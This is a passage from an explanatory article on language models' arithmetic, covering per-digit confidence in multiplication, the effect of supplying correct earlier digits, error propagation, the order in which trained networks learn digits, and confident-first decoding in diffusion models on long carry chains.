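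The last digit is further evidence of guessing. Long multiplication starts with the units column, so a model that had worked through the whole calculation should have had the last digit available. It could in principle lose that digit or misplace it in the answer, but it would be odd for a model to compute 25 single-digit products well enough to be 87 per cent confident of the first digit and then do no better than a frequency guess on the simplest of them.

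Rounding each operand to one significant figure, as in 600 × 400, is nevertheless too crude to explain these results. It fails on 347 × 231 = 80,157, for example, where it gives 300 × 200 = 60,000. For operands drawn uniformly, it gives the correct first digit in about 67 per cent of problems, well below the three models' averages of 0.81, 0.85 and 0.95. Rounding to two significant figures would be right in roughly 96 per cent of problems with long operands, which is close to Mistral's average. The Llama models fall between the two, but dropout itself adds errors, so their estimates without it may be better than these figures suggest. The rounding hypothesis fits the averages only if "rounding" means an estimate that uses at least part of the second digit of each operand.

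These calculations concern averages, which other processes could also produce. Gambardella and colleagues did not look inside the models or test pairs of problems on either side of a digit boundary. They consider rounding likely because a model can do 600 × 400, and because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, tends to find shortcuts.

### Uncertainty about where the number ends

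The commonest prediction in the sixth position of 592 × 392 was not a digit. Both Llama models most often ended the number there, after five digits. The 20 per cent for 4 therefore combines two questions, whether there is a sixth digit at all and which digit it is. In terms of probabilities,

P(4) = P(the number continues) × P(4 | the number continues)

If half the samples ended the number, for instance, 4 would make up 40 per cent of the rest. The exact share that ended is unknown, but it must have been at least as large as the share with a 4, so 4 made up at least a quarter of the samples that continued.

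The prompt may have encouraged the early ending. Gambardella and colleagues' appendix shows that both solved examples have five-digit answers, while 232,064 has six digits. About 17 per cent of products of random three-digit numbers have five digits, so two random examples would both have five-digit answers about 3 per cent of the time. The averages in the table come from randomly generated examples and should be less affected by this bias.

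The units digit of a model's answer also doesn't always fall in the expected position. If the correct answer has six digits and the model writes 23204, leaving out a middle digit, its last digit is correct, but a test that checks the sixth position marks it wrong. Dropping or adding a digit is easier in longer answers, so part of the decline in last-digit confidence may reflect trouble with counting places. The first digit doesn't have this problem, because it is always in the first position, however long the answer is.

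To get the last digit right in free generation, a model has to multiply two single digits and recognize that it has reached the units place. The study's confidence figure does not separate these two abilities. This weakens the claim that the models fail at an easy task, because Gambardella and colleagues consider only the multiplication when they argue that any reasonable model should get the last digit right.

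### Models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of the study that uses plain token probabilities on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work, *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, measured accuracy instead of token probability, in models given extra training on multiplication. Accuracy was above 95 per cent on the first and last digits and fell to about 10 per cent in the middle. The weakness on the last digit found in 2024 is therefore not a permanent limitation of this kind of network.

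Gambardella and colleagues thought their finding would be hard to check on other models because few open models had been trained with dropout. But only checks that use Monte Carlo dropout need such a model. Anyone with an open model's weights can run the prompt once without dropout and read the probability of each digit and, separately, the probability that the number ends. Models that write one digit per token would give the closest comparison, and Baeumel and colleagues list Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 as such models.

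Such a replication would need longer operands than those in 592 × 392. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested how well recent models multiply four-digit numbers without writing out steps. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 per cent of the products right when the prompt included ten solved examples.

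## What changes when the correct earlier digits are supplied

When a model generates the whole product itself, low confidence in the last digit may come from trouble with the units digits of the operands or from mistakes earlier in the answer. To remove those mistakes, Gambardella and colleagues ran a second experiment with every correct digit except the last in the prompt, so that it ended in "592*392=23206". They again counted the top token over 100 runs with dropout. Confidence in the final 4 doubled in Llama 2-7B and more than tripled in Llama 2-13B, where most samples now gave the right digit.

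The table shows the average confidence in the correct last digit when the correct earlier digits are supplied. The figures in brackets show the rise over free generation. The bottom row is the mean over all 16 combinations of operand lengths, calculated from the study's figures.

| Digits in each operand | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.64 (+0.12) | 0.82 (+0.04) | 0.85 (+0.11) |
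| 3 × 3 | 0.45 (+0.23) | 0.68 (+0.28) | 0.85 (+0.15) |
| 4 × 4 | 0.38 (+0.18) | 0.56 (+0.27) | 0.77 (+0.49) |
| 5 × 5 | 0.25 (+0.14) | 0.43 (+0.30) | 0.55 (+0.33) |
| All combinations | 0.40 (+0.16) | 0.58 (+0.21) | 0.73 (+0.27) |

Supplying the correct earlier digits raised average confidence on products of two five-digit numbers from 0.11 to 0.25 in Llama 2-7B, from 0.13 to 0.43 in Llama 2-13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 in Mistral-7B. Each average covers only ten problems, but confidence rose in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and operand lengths. The only clear fall was in Mistral-7B, from 0.70 to 0.62 on four-digit by three-digit products.

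This is odd, because the last digit doesn't depend on the others. For 592 × 392, it is 4 whether the text before it is 23206 or 81937. A model that multiplied the units digits would give 4 the same probability in both cases.

### Free generation as an average over prefixes

Confidence in free generation is an average of the confidence after each possible prefix, weighted by how often the model writes that prefix:

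C(free) = Σ P(prefix) × C(prefix), taken over all prefixes

This is exact for token probabilities. For Monte Carlo dropout it is an approximation, because the random zeros that affected the earlier digits may also affect the last one. If q is the probability that the model writes all the earlier digits correctly, the sum splits into two parts:

C(free) = q × C(correct) + (1 − q) × C(wrong)

For Llama 2-13B on five-digit operands, C(free) is 0.13 and C(correct) is 0.43. The study doesn't report q, but it must be very small, since the model has to get eight or nine digits in a row right. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that even GPT-4, a much stronger model, got only 5 of 100 such products right. C(wrong) is 0.13 if q is practically zero and 0.11 if q is 0.05. Either way, after a wrong prefix the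 model does no better on the last digit than a frequency guess, which averages 0.145.

This model therefore shows measurable skill at the last digit of long products only after a correct prefix. Even then, a confidence of 0.43 is poor for a digit that needs one entry of the times table. The correct prefix closes only about a third of the gap between 0.13 and certainty. A process that multiplied the units digits in one sample out of three and guessed from digit frequencies in the rest would also average 0.43. On this reading, Mistral would multiply the units digits in nearly half of the samples and Llama 2-7B in about an eighth.

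A language model can get part of the digit right without the full rule. *Close enough?* (2026) suggests that models retain a digit's parity more robustly than its exact value.

Guessing by frequency, given only whether the product is odd or even, would average 0.23 over many problems, close to Llama 2-7B's 0.25. The best possible guess from the same information would average 0.36. Llama 2-13B and Mistral score above that, so they appear to use more than this information.

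Mistral's confidence may also have varied widely between problems. The study gives a standard deviation of 0.35 around the mean of 0.55, compared with 0.07 in free generation. If these figures describe the spread across the ten problems, Mistral was close to certain on some and close to guessing on others. For example, five problems at 0.9 and five at 0.2 would give exactly this mean and standard deviation.

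The small rise for two-digit operands is hard to interpret because it equals (1 − q) × (C(correct) − C(wrong)). Llama 2-13B's rise of 0.04 could mean that the model usually wrote the earlier digits correctly, or that wrong digits lowered C only slightly.

### Errors that lead to further errors

Gambardella and colleagues find the familiar argument that a language model's mistakes compound insufficient, because a mistake in a middle digit is no reason for a mistake in the last. That argument holds that a longer answer is less likely to be entirely right because every token has some chance of being wrong. They suggest instead that the model's internal state reflects that the text so far is wrong, and that the model then continues with more wrong text. This would fit with its training to predict text, since a document with one wrong sum may well contain others.

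The experiment alone doesn't establish this explanation. A model's hidden states differ after any two different prefixes, so its output can differ even if it doesn't represent the earlier digits as wrong. To follow one error with more because it is an error, the model would first have to recognize that a digit is wrong. It is worst at producing the middle digits, so it may not recognize errors there.

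However, detecting an error may be easier than avoiding it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small classifiers on the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers. Just before the model wrote its answer, the classifiers predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy whether the first digit would be wrong. A model that makes errors can therefore contain information about them. This result is for addition, and it doesn't show that later digits depend on that information.

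The best evidence that errors can spread to steps that don't depend on them comes from a different task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Past errors therefore didn't change what the model had to do next, much as wrong middle digits don't change the last digit of a product.

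Accuracy on the hundredth turn still fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It did not fall in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning first. These results make the suggestion about last digits more plausible for direct answers, although errors across a hundred turns are a much stronger signal than one wrong digit.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the conversation already contained a wrong answer, performance fell by 38 per cent on mathematical problems and 40 per cent on coding. For problems that a model always solved, the wrong answer was a random number between 0 and 100, so it did not have to be one the model would have given itself. Gemini wrote out reasoning in these tests, which suggests that reasoning does not always protect a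 model. But much of the fall came from models repeating the wrong answer, and a model writing the last digit of a product has no earlier last digit to repeat.

Correlations between early and late errors are weaker evidence that one causes the other. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that, in most of its tasks, each part of a long answer is more likely to be right when more of the earlier parts are right. Hard problems would produce this pattern even if no error caused another, because they make every part of the answer harder. Gambardella and colleagues control for difficulty by comparing the same products with and without the correct earlier digits supplied.

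By contrast, results on addition suggest that one wrong digit doesn't generally spoil the digits after it. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined sums on which models mishandled a carry and found that the answers usually differed from the correct ones in only a few digits. If errors generally spread, the answers should differ in more digits. The paper also models carry errors as independent coin flips and often gets a close fit. That fit is weaker evidence that errors don't spread, because the chance of a fully correct answer depends only on what happens before the first error.

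### Unfamiliar text

A simpler explanation is that wrong products are unlike the model's training text. During training, a language model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, but in use it continues from its own output. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021) calls this mismatch exposure bias. Most products in the training text are presumably correct, so the model has rarely been trained to predict the last digit after wrong ones, and what it learned might not carry over.

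Hardly any products of long operands can have appeared in the training text, so for these problems familiarity can't mean that the model remembers the correct answer. A prefix such as 23206 is not unusual as a string of digits. It is right or wrong only as the start of the answer to 592 × 392, so a model that finds wrong prefixes unfamiliar must be responding to some relation between the operands and the answer. The familiarity and error-detection explanations are therefore more similar than they first seem, because both require some sensitivity to whether the digits are correct, though only one of them has the model go on to favour further errors.

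A model can still get a digit right after a prefix unlike any it saw in training. Qiu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random multiplications, always with correct answers, and then let it generate answers freely. On products of five-digit numbers, it got the last digit right 100 per cent of the time, but most of the middle digits right only about 10 per cent of the time. None of its complete answers was right, so every one must have contained a mistake before the last digit. The table of results doesn't state the order in which the network wrote the digits, but its figures match those given elsewhere in the paper for ordinary order, with the last digit written last.

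The network was never trained on wrong prefixes, yet they did not change its last digit. A model that has learned a rule well can evidently still apply it after a wrong prefix. The low confidence of Llama 2 and Mistral after wrong prefixes therefore suggests that they had not learned the rule well. Their confidence of 0.25 to 0.55 after correct prefixes is consistent with this.

### The length of the number

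Supplying the earlier digits also prevents mistakes about the length of the number, which count as errors on the last digit in free generation. When the experimenter supplies the first five digits of 232064, the model has one digit left to produce. Any five digits, correct or not, would have the same effect.

Uncertainty about length could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose Llama 2-13B gives the correct last digit a confidence of 0.43 when it is writing in the right position, and never gets it right otherwise. If it reached the right position in 30 per cent of samples, its average confidence in free generation would be 0.13. Length errors would therefore have to affect at least 70 per cent of samples. That is a high proportion, but the most common output in the sixth position of 592 × 392 was the end of the number.

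Even with the correct prefix, the model can still stop after 23206, which would match the five-digit answers in the solved examples. The correct digits may make this less likely, because the answer must end in 4. A model that had written 23204 might reasonably stop there, but 23206 ends in 6, which implies that a digit is missing.

An experimenter could measure this effect without a new prompt by applying the softmax to the ten digits alone. If 4 has the same share of the digit probability after correct and wrong prefixes of equal length, the values of the earlier digits don't matter. Qiu and colleagues' network had no uncertainty about length, because its answers to these problems always filled ten places. The fact that it always got the last digit right is therefore consistent with length causing much of the trouble in general-purpose models.

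### Information in the correct digits

Correct earlier digits are not needed to find the last digit, but they do contain information about it. Casting out nines, an old method for checking arithmetic, illustrates this. It replaces each number by the sum of its digits, and repeats the step until one digit remains:

1. For 592, the sum is 5 + 9 + 2 = 16, and 1 + 6 = 7.
2. For 392, the sum is 3 + 9 + 2 = 14, and 1 + 4 = 5.
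3. Multiplying the results gives 7 × 5 = 35, and 3 + 5 = 8, so the digits of the product must also reduce to 8.
4. The known digits of 23206_ add up to 13, which reduces to 4. The missing digit must therefore be 4.

The method works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. It determines the missing digit unless 0 and 9 both fit.

Divisibility by eight gives the same result. Since 592 is 8 × 74, the last three digits of the product must form a multiple of 8, and 064 is the only one that begins with 06. The prefix can even determine a missing operand digit. In 592 × 39_ = 23206_, only a 2 fits the first gap, because 592 × 391 is 231,472 and 592 × 393 is 232,656.

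There is no evidence that language models use any of these methods. To cast out nines, a model would have to combine all the digits of both operands and of the prefix, which is far more work than computing 2 × 2. Bai and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on multiplication represented digits with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 units, but none that repeat every 9. This result comes from only one network, but it doesn't support the idea that models cast out nines.

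A process that doesn't use both units digits is no longer limited to 0.27 once the prompt contains the correct earlier digits. Llama 2-13B's 0.43 therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that the model sometimes multiplied the units digits.

### Prefixes that would separate the explanations

No one appears to have published a test of these explanations on the digits of a product that a model writes directly. Such a test would need only an open model and a few changed prefixes. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the last digit of 592 × 392, counting only the probability assigned to digits.

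| Prefix | Change from the correct prefix | If only length matters | If the model responds to errors | If it casts out nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23206 | None | High confidence in 4 | High confidence in 4 | 4 |
| 23706 | One middle digit altered | Equally high | Lower | 8 |
| 22306 | Two digits exchanged | Equally high | Lower | 4 |
| 81937 | Random digits | Equally high | Probably lowest | 7 |

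The altered middle digit is the most informative case. The number still has the right length, begins correctly and has the right digit before the gap, so only a model sensitive to the middle of the product should react. If confidence stays high after 23706 and falls after 81937, the model is probably responding to gross mistakes, such as a wrong first digit. Wrong prefixes that the model generated would also be useful to test, because they contain the mistakes it actually makes. Without dropout, token probabilities depend only on the text, so an experimenter can paste such a prefix into the prompt without changing the result.

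These prefixes would not show whether a model is continuing an error or is unfamiliar with wrong products, but incorrect solved examples might. If the prompt starts with two incorrect multiplications and ends with the correct prefix 23206, a model that follows errors with more errors should become less confident that the next digit is 4. If only the digits of the current answer matter, the examples should have little effect.

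Researchers have used similar changes for other purposes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) replaced single digits and pairs of neighbouring digits in worked multiplications. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) altered number sequences without changing the correct next number, and tested whether models still found it. The correct last digit is likewise 4 for every prefix in the table.

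Such a test should alter digits in several positions, because the digit just before the gap in a product could influence the model merely by being the most recent. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examined a similar problem in experiments that corrupt a model's written reasoning to find out which steps matter. Corrupting the final steps had a large effect, but the effect shrank by a factor of 19 once the researchers removed the sentence stating the answer, because the models had mostly been following that sentence. The test problems should also cover all ten last digits, since a general preference for 0 or 4 could otherwise look like knowledge of the rule.

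### Locating a failure

Machine translation researchers used correct prefixes in this way before large language models existed. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) compared ordinary translation with translation in which the model always received the correct earlier words. From English to Chinese, the correct words raised the score by 1.70 points in the first half of the sentence and 2.64 in the second, so errors did accumulate. From English to German, the second half still scored lower than the first with correct words supplied (8.36 against 9.43), a difference that accumulated errors could not explain.

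For arithmetic, one forward pass over the question and its correct answer gives the model's prediction for every digit. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) uses this to check products quickly. If the most probable token is correct at every position, a model that always writes its most probable token will produce the whole answer correctly. Otherwise, the first mismatch shows where it will go wrong, unless the mismatch is only a space or a comma, in which case the method falls back on free generation.

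When a digit stays wrong even after a correct prefix, earlier mistakes can't be the cause. Bai and colleagues trained transformers by the standard method, which always supplies the correct earlier digits, so the training loss for each digit measures how well the model predicts it given those digits. The networks wrote the units digit first. Their loss fell almost to zero for the first two digits from the right and for the leftmost digit, and later fell for the third from the right, but it never did for the four digits in between. A larger network with 12 layers had the same problem. These models lacked a working method for the middle digits.

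If the model predicts a digit better after being given the correct earlier digits, the result is harder to interpret, because those digits may have kept an error from spreading, settled the length of the answer or supplied extra information. The first digit can't be tested this way because no digits come before it.

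## What models trained only on arithmetic learn first

Multiplication problems make up a tiny part of a general-purpose model's training text. Low confidence in the last digit of a product could therefore mean that the rule for it is hard to learn, or only that the model saw few examples. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by training a model on arithmetic alone and tracking its accuracy on each digit. In these experiments, models learn the first and last digits of a product early, and the middle digits late or never.

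### A U-shaped curve

*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* reports on two pretrained models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, that were trained further only on products of three- to five-digit numbers. The training sets had between 6,480 and 64,800 problems, with a space between neighbouring digits so that each digit was a separate token. Accuracy was more than 95 per cent at both ends of the answer, even with the smallest training set. In the middle it fell to 10 per cent, which is no better than picking a digit at random. Accuracy plotted against digit position is therefore U-shaped, and the dip was most pronounced for the longest operands.

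The models can't have memorized the products, because even the largest training set contained only a small fraction of them. But if the operands were random, each of the 100 pairs of units digits appeared about 65 times in the smallest set.

Satariyan and colleagues tracked how a network learned each digit of the product of two four-digit numbers. It learned the two outermost digits first, then the next pair inwards, and so on to the middle two. When the researchers removed the spaces between digits, the network never learned the middle digits, even after training for twice as long. So a network with middling accuracy on whole answers has typically learned several positions and still fails at a few.

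Overall digit accuracy can be misleading. The small networks that Bai and colleagues trained by the standard method got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers. If each digit had an independent 81 per cent chance of being right, about 19 per cent of the eight-digit answers would have been entirely correct.

### Subgroup quality

*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* explains the U with a measure called subgroup quality. A subgroup is a choice of some operand digits and one digit of the answer. Its quality measures how well the chosen operand digits predict the answer digit without the rest:

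1. Replace all the other operand digits with 0.
2. Multiply the resulting numbers.
3. Check whether the product has the correct digit in the chosen position.
4. Repeat for every problem in the dataset. The quality is the share of problems for which the digit is correct.

The table works through one of the paper's examples, 47 × 56 = 2632, keeping one digit of each operand at a time.

| Digits kept | Product | Thousands digit (correct: 2) | Hundreds digit (correct: 6) | Tens digit (correct: 3) | Units digit (correct: 2) |
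|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 40 × 50 = 2000 | **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | 40 × 6 = 0240 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 and 5 | 7 × 50 = 0350 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 and 6 | 7 × 6 = 0042 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **2** |

Here, the two tens digits give the correct first digit and the two units digits give the correct last digit, but no pair gives either middle digit. Across all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, the units digits always predict the last digit of the product, so that subgroup has a quality of 1. The tens digits predict the thousands digit in 58 per cent of cases, counting a missing thousands digit as 0. For the tens digit of the product, the best pair of operand digits has a quality of only 0.17.

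The rule for the first digit is much weaker than the rule for the last. It fails on the paper's own example, 93 × 47 = 4371, because 90 × 40 is 3600, which starts with 3, not 4. Predicting the most common thousands digit for each pair of tens digits would work better than multiplying them, but it would still be right only 79 per cent of the time. The limit is roughly the same for longer operands. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B got more than 95 per cent of first digits right, so they must have used more than the leading digit of each operand, as Llama 2 and Mistral did.

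The paper uses C₁ inconsistently, for the first digit of the answer in the definition of a subgroup and for the units digit in the explanation of the U. The formula for quality also differs from that explanation. Taken literally, the formula compares the whole masked product with the single answer digit, so for the units digit of 47 × 56 it would require 42 to equal 2. It would also give the rule for the last digit a quality of 0.42, although that rule never fails. The figures above follow the explanation.

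### Shortcuts or multiplication?

The paper concludes that language models learn a series of shortcuts instead of learning to multiply. According to the paper, they start with the shortcuts that need the fewest operand digits and add ones that need more digits when the earlier ones no longer reduce the error. The evidence for this order is good, but it is much less clear that the models are learning something other than multiplication.

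The last-digit shortcut is exact and is also the first step of long multiplication, so a model that has learned it has learned the units column. The subgroup at the other end of the series keeps every operand digit, so its masked product is the full product. Subgroup quality shows which digits a prediction could rely on but not how a model combines them, so it can't distinguish a large collection of shortcuts from an algorithm that uses the same digits. Someone who had learned only the first two columns of long multiplication would also get the rightmost digits of the answer right but not the middle ones.

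The researchers also looked for direct signs that the models used long multiplication. They trained the two models on two-digit products and then tested them on partial products, the intermediate results of several written methods. For the standard method, which breaks 12 × 34 into 12 × 30 and 12 × 4, Llama's accuracy rose by 41 percentage points and Gemma's by 4. But training the models on partial products before full products lowered their accuracy on the full products, by 4 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma. The researchers argue that a model that used partial products should have benefited. This is fairly weak evidence that the models don't use them, because a model that knows the partial products still has to learn to add them, and training on one kind of problem can worsen performance on another.

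These models had not learned to multiply by the end of their training, since they were guessing the middle digits. But the U alone doesn't show that a model will stay at that stage. The spaced networks that Satariyan and colleagues trained passed through it and went on to learn the middle digits. Bai and colleagues found the same progression in a network that reached 99 per cent accuracy on whole products.

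### What a network that can multiply stores

Bai and colleagues examined a network that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any working. It had two layers with four attention heads each, and it wrote all numbers with the units digit first. Standard training on 80,800 products had failed with this design, so the researchers used a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included written working between the question and the answer. With each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until none was left. The finished network got all 1,000 new test products right.

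It stores products of single digits as it reads the question and retrieves them when it needs them. The hundreds digit of an answer is a good example. In 592 × 392, the hundreds column contains 5 × 2, 9 × 9 and 2 × 3, plus a carry from the tens. For the corresponding column of its four-digit problems, the network works as follows:

1. When it reads the units digit of the second number, the first layer copies information about the pair corresponding to 5 and 2 to that position.
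2. Two digits later, it does the same for the pairs corresponding to 9 and 9 and to 2 and 3.
3. It collects the two pairs in the tens column, which it needs for the carry, at the position where the units digit of the answer stands.
4. When it is about to write the hundreds digit, the second layer looks back at these positions and combines what they contain.

An attention head stores a weighted sum of the vectors for two digits, with a separate location for each pair. Later parts of the network can convert that location into a product. The network therefore finishes some of the work for a middle digit before it writes any of the answer.

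To check this account, the researchers changed single operand digits and measured the effect on each answer digit's logits. In the successful network, the middle digits responded to all the operand digits they should depend on, but some of these effects were missing in the network with standard training. The researchers also fitted a linear formula that predicts a column's total, including the carry from the previous column, from the hidden state. For the hundreds column of 592 × 392, this total is 100, which gives both the digit, 0, and the carry to the next column, 10. The formula was much more accurate for the successful network, so its hidden states contain the quantity that exact computation needs.

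This finding led Bai and colleagues to a simpler training method. They returned to standard training, with no written working, but also required the network to predict each column's total. Accuracy on whole products rose from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The network still learned the two lowest digits and the leading digit first, then the remaining digits from the outside in, so a network can go through a U-shaped stage and later learn exact multiplication. The researchers acknowledge that the extra target is a strong hint designed for this one task. The result shows that a small transformer can represent the method, but not that ordinary language models find it.

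Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of standard training to long-range dependencies, meaning that a middle digit depends on many digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and computing each digit in a fixed number of layers. Wei arranged binary multiplication on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to repeatedly apply one rule that involves only neighbouring cells. After training on numbers of up to 6 bits, it got every product right in tests of up to 4,096 bits. The grid makes the task easier, because it already contains the product of every pair of bits and leaves only the adding and carrying. Transformers given the same grid learned each single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it. These results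 suggest that the middle digits are hard for a model that must produce them in a single pass, but much easier for a process that can take more steps as the numbers grow.

### Easy to learn but not in use

A model can learn to predict the last digit of a product from a few thousand examples, yet Llama 2 and Mistral, trained on vast amounts of text, did badly on it. These results are compatible because, although Llama 2 can surely answer 2 × 2 when that is the whole question, in a long product it also has to find the units digits and keep its place in the answer.

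Learning the rule for the last digit is worthwhile for a model trained only on products, because the format never changes and every problem rewards getting that digit right. Long products are rare in general text, so learning the rule would reduce a model's average prediction error there by very little. This is probably the main reason the two kinds of model differ, although no one has tested it on the models that Gambardella and colleagues used. Confidence in the last digit then indicates whether a model applies the rule in this setting, not whether it could learn to.

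A network trained only on arithmetic does not always learn an exact local rule first. *Shattered Compositionality* describes small transformers that learned to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The units digit of such a sum depends only on the four numbers' units digits, but the transformers learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. Pythia-1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, learned the digits in the same order when the researchers trained it further on these sums. When the small transformers learned to multiply a long number by a single digit, they learned the digits of the product from both ends inwards.

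The paper explains the order by how much information each input digit gives on its own. With random operands, knowing one units digit of the four-number sum leaves all ten final digits equally likely, and so does knowing three of them. A network that has learned only part of the rule therefore predicts the last digit no better than chance. Larger input digits in the hundreds place, however, make a larger thousands digit more likely, so the network can start learning that relationship immediately. Learning the higher digits then makes the lower ones easier to learn. For instance, once a network has some representation of a carry of 3 from the units column, it can narrow the sum of the four units digits to between 30 and 36, and within that range each digit gives some information about the last digit of the answer.

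An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, the networks failed to learn any of the lower digits, including the units. In case the random digits had disrupted training, the researchers also ran a test that kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the training objective. The lower digits again stayed at about 90 per cent error.

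The same reasoning would explain why products are different. The units digit of one factor gives some information about the last digit of the product, so a network can improve gradually from a partial rule to the full one.

Before these studies, the usual remedy for poor arithmetic was to reverse the order of the answer's digits. Lee and colleagues trained networks to write sums with the units digit first, which makes each step simpler, and the networks went abruptly from failing at three-digit sums to getting them all right. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, found a similar benefit for multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit. Reversing the answer raised accuracy from 66.2 to 83.6 per cent with one attention head and from 91.2 to 99.9 per cent with six. But the networks that failed under standard training in Bai and colleagues' study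 already wrote the units digit first. For sums of four numbers, *Shattered Compositionality* found that networks learned faster overall with the ordinary order, and that reversing the answer did not change which digits they learned first.

### Writing the most confident digits first

Most language models have to write an answer from left to right, so their confidence doesn't affect which position they fill next. Masked diffusion models start with an answer that is all blanks and can fill them in any order. They usually fill the position whose most probable token has the highest probability, then recompute the probabilities for the rest. This would be a sensible way to do arithmetic if high confidence meant that the model had finished computing a digit.

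Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested it on the addition of two 32-digit numbers. Addition is convenient because the operands show exactly where each carry comes from. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always passes on a carry, and one whose digits add up to 8 or less never does. A column that adds up to 9 passes on whatever it receives, so a row of such columns can transmit a carry over a long distance:

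52438 + 17564 = 70002

52438 + 17561 = 69999

In both sums, the leading column is 5 + 1 and the next three columns each add up to 9. The first digit of the answer is 7 or 6 depending on the units column, four places away. A process that used only the nearest three columns couldn't distinguish the two sums. This limitation would rarely matter on random problems, since the chance that a column adds up to 9 is one in ten, and the chance that three in a row do is one in a thousand.

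Kim and No trained a two-layer network with 350,000 parameters on 20,000 random additions, hiding random digits of the answers for it to fill in. They then compared having the same network start with the digit it predicted with the most confidence and having it work from right to left. When it worked from right to left, it had already written the digit to the right of the one it was predicting. Comparing that digit with the operand digits above it reveals the carry. In a column that adds up to 9, for example, a 0 in the answer means a carry came in, and a 9 means none did.

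They repeated the experiment with two training methods that adapt a network to filling in its most confident digit first. PUMA trains the network on partly completed answers in which the correct digits appear in order of the network's confidence. PAPL gives more weight to digits to whose correct value the network already assigns a high probability. The table shows the percentage of complete answers that were right, and "Confident" means most confident digit first.

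| Minimum length of carry chain | Random masking, confident | Random masking, right to left | PUMA, confident | PUMA, right to left | PAPL, confident | PAPL, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 86.8 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 94.2 |
| 12 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 61.8 | 72.4 |
| 20 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 82.6 | 100.0 | 46.2 | 58.0 |
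| 24 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 86.8 | 100.0 | 25.4 | 30.8 |
| 28 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

With ordinary random masking, filling in the most confident digits first lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The large drops follow training that favours confident predictions. The PUMA network still got every test sum right when it worked from right to left, so it could do the calculation and failed only because it wrote some digits too early. The PAPL network failed on the longest carry chains in either order, so a better order could not fix those errors. All three networks were nearly perfect on ordinary problems, so a test without deliberately chosen carry chains would not have revealed the difference.

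The errors occur at the digit just to the left of a chain, such as the 7 in 70002. When the network trained with random masking got this digit wrong, it had usually written it while most of the chain was still blank (a median of 82 per cent). The PUMA network wrote the digit before any part of the chain in 751 of 2,281 cases. All 751 predictions followed the same local rule, which assumes that a carry comes in if and only if the column itself adds up to 10 or more. The digit was right in the 441 cases where this assumption matched the true carry and wrong in the other 310. In every case, the network was confident enough in the digit to choose it ahead of all the others.

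The same weakness appears in LLaDA-8B, a general-purpose diffusion model that Kim and No tested without further training. On 200 additions with a chain of 28 columns, it got 91.5 per cent right when it filled in its most confident predictions first and 100 per cent right when it filled in the digits from right to left. Of its 17 wrong answers, 15 had an error in the digit to the left of the chain. The model had given those wrong digits an average probability of 0.96 when about half of the chain was still blank.

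## What wrong digits reveal about the process

Several processes can lead to the same right answer, but they tend to go wrong in different ways. The table gives four invented wrong answers to 592 × 392, which equals 232,064.

| Process | Wrong answer | Difference from 232,064 | Digits still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency guess | 148,620 | −83,444 | None |
| Estimate | 233,718 | +1,654 | First two |
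| Long multiplication without the carry of 3 into the hundreds column | 231,764 | −300 | First two and last two |
| Long multiplication without 592 × 90 | 178,784 | −53,280 | Last one |

The digits of a frequency guess have no particular relation to the right ones, and the lower digits of an estimate are right only by chance. But after a slip in an exact procedure, the difference between the wrong answer and the right one has a simple form. The forgotten carry, for example, makes the answer exactly 300 too small and doesn't affect the tens or units. Leaving out 592 × 90 makes the answer 23 per cent too small, which looks like a poor guess until someone works out the difference.

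A single wrong answer rarely identifies the process that produced it, because so many slips are possible that one may match the answer by chance. Researchers therefore define a few kinds of mistake in advance and count how many of a model's errors match them.

### Long sums

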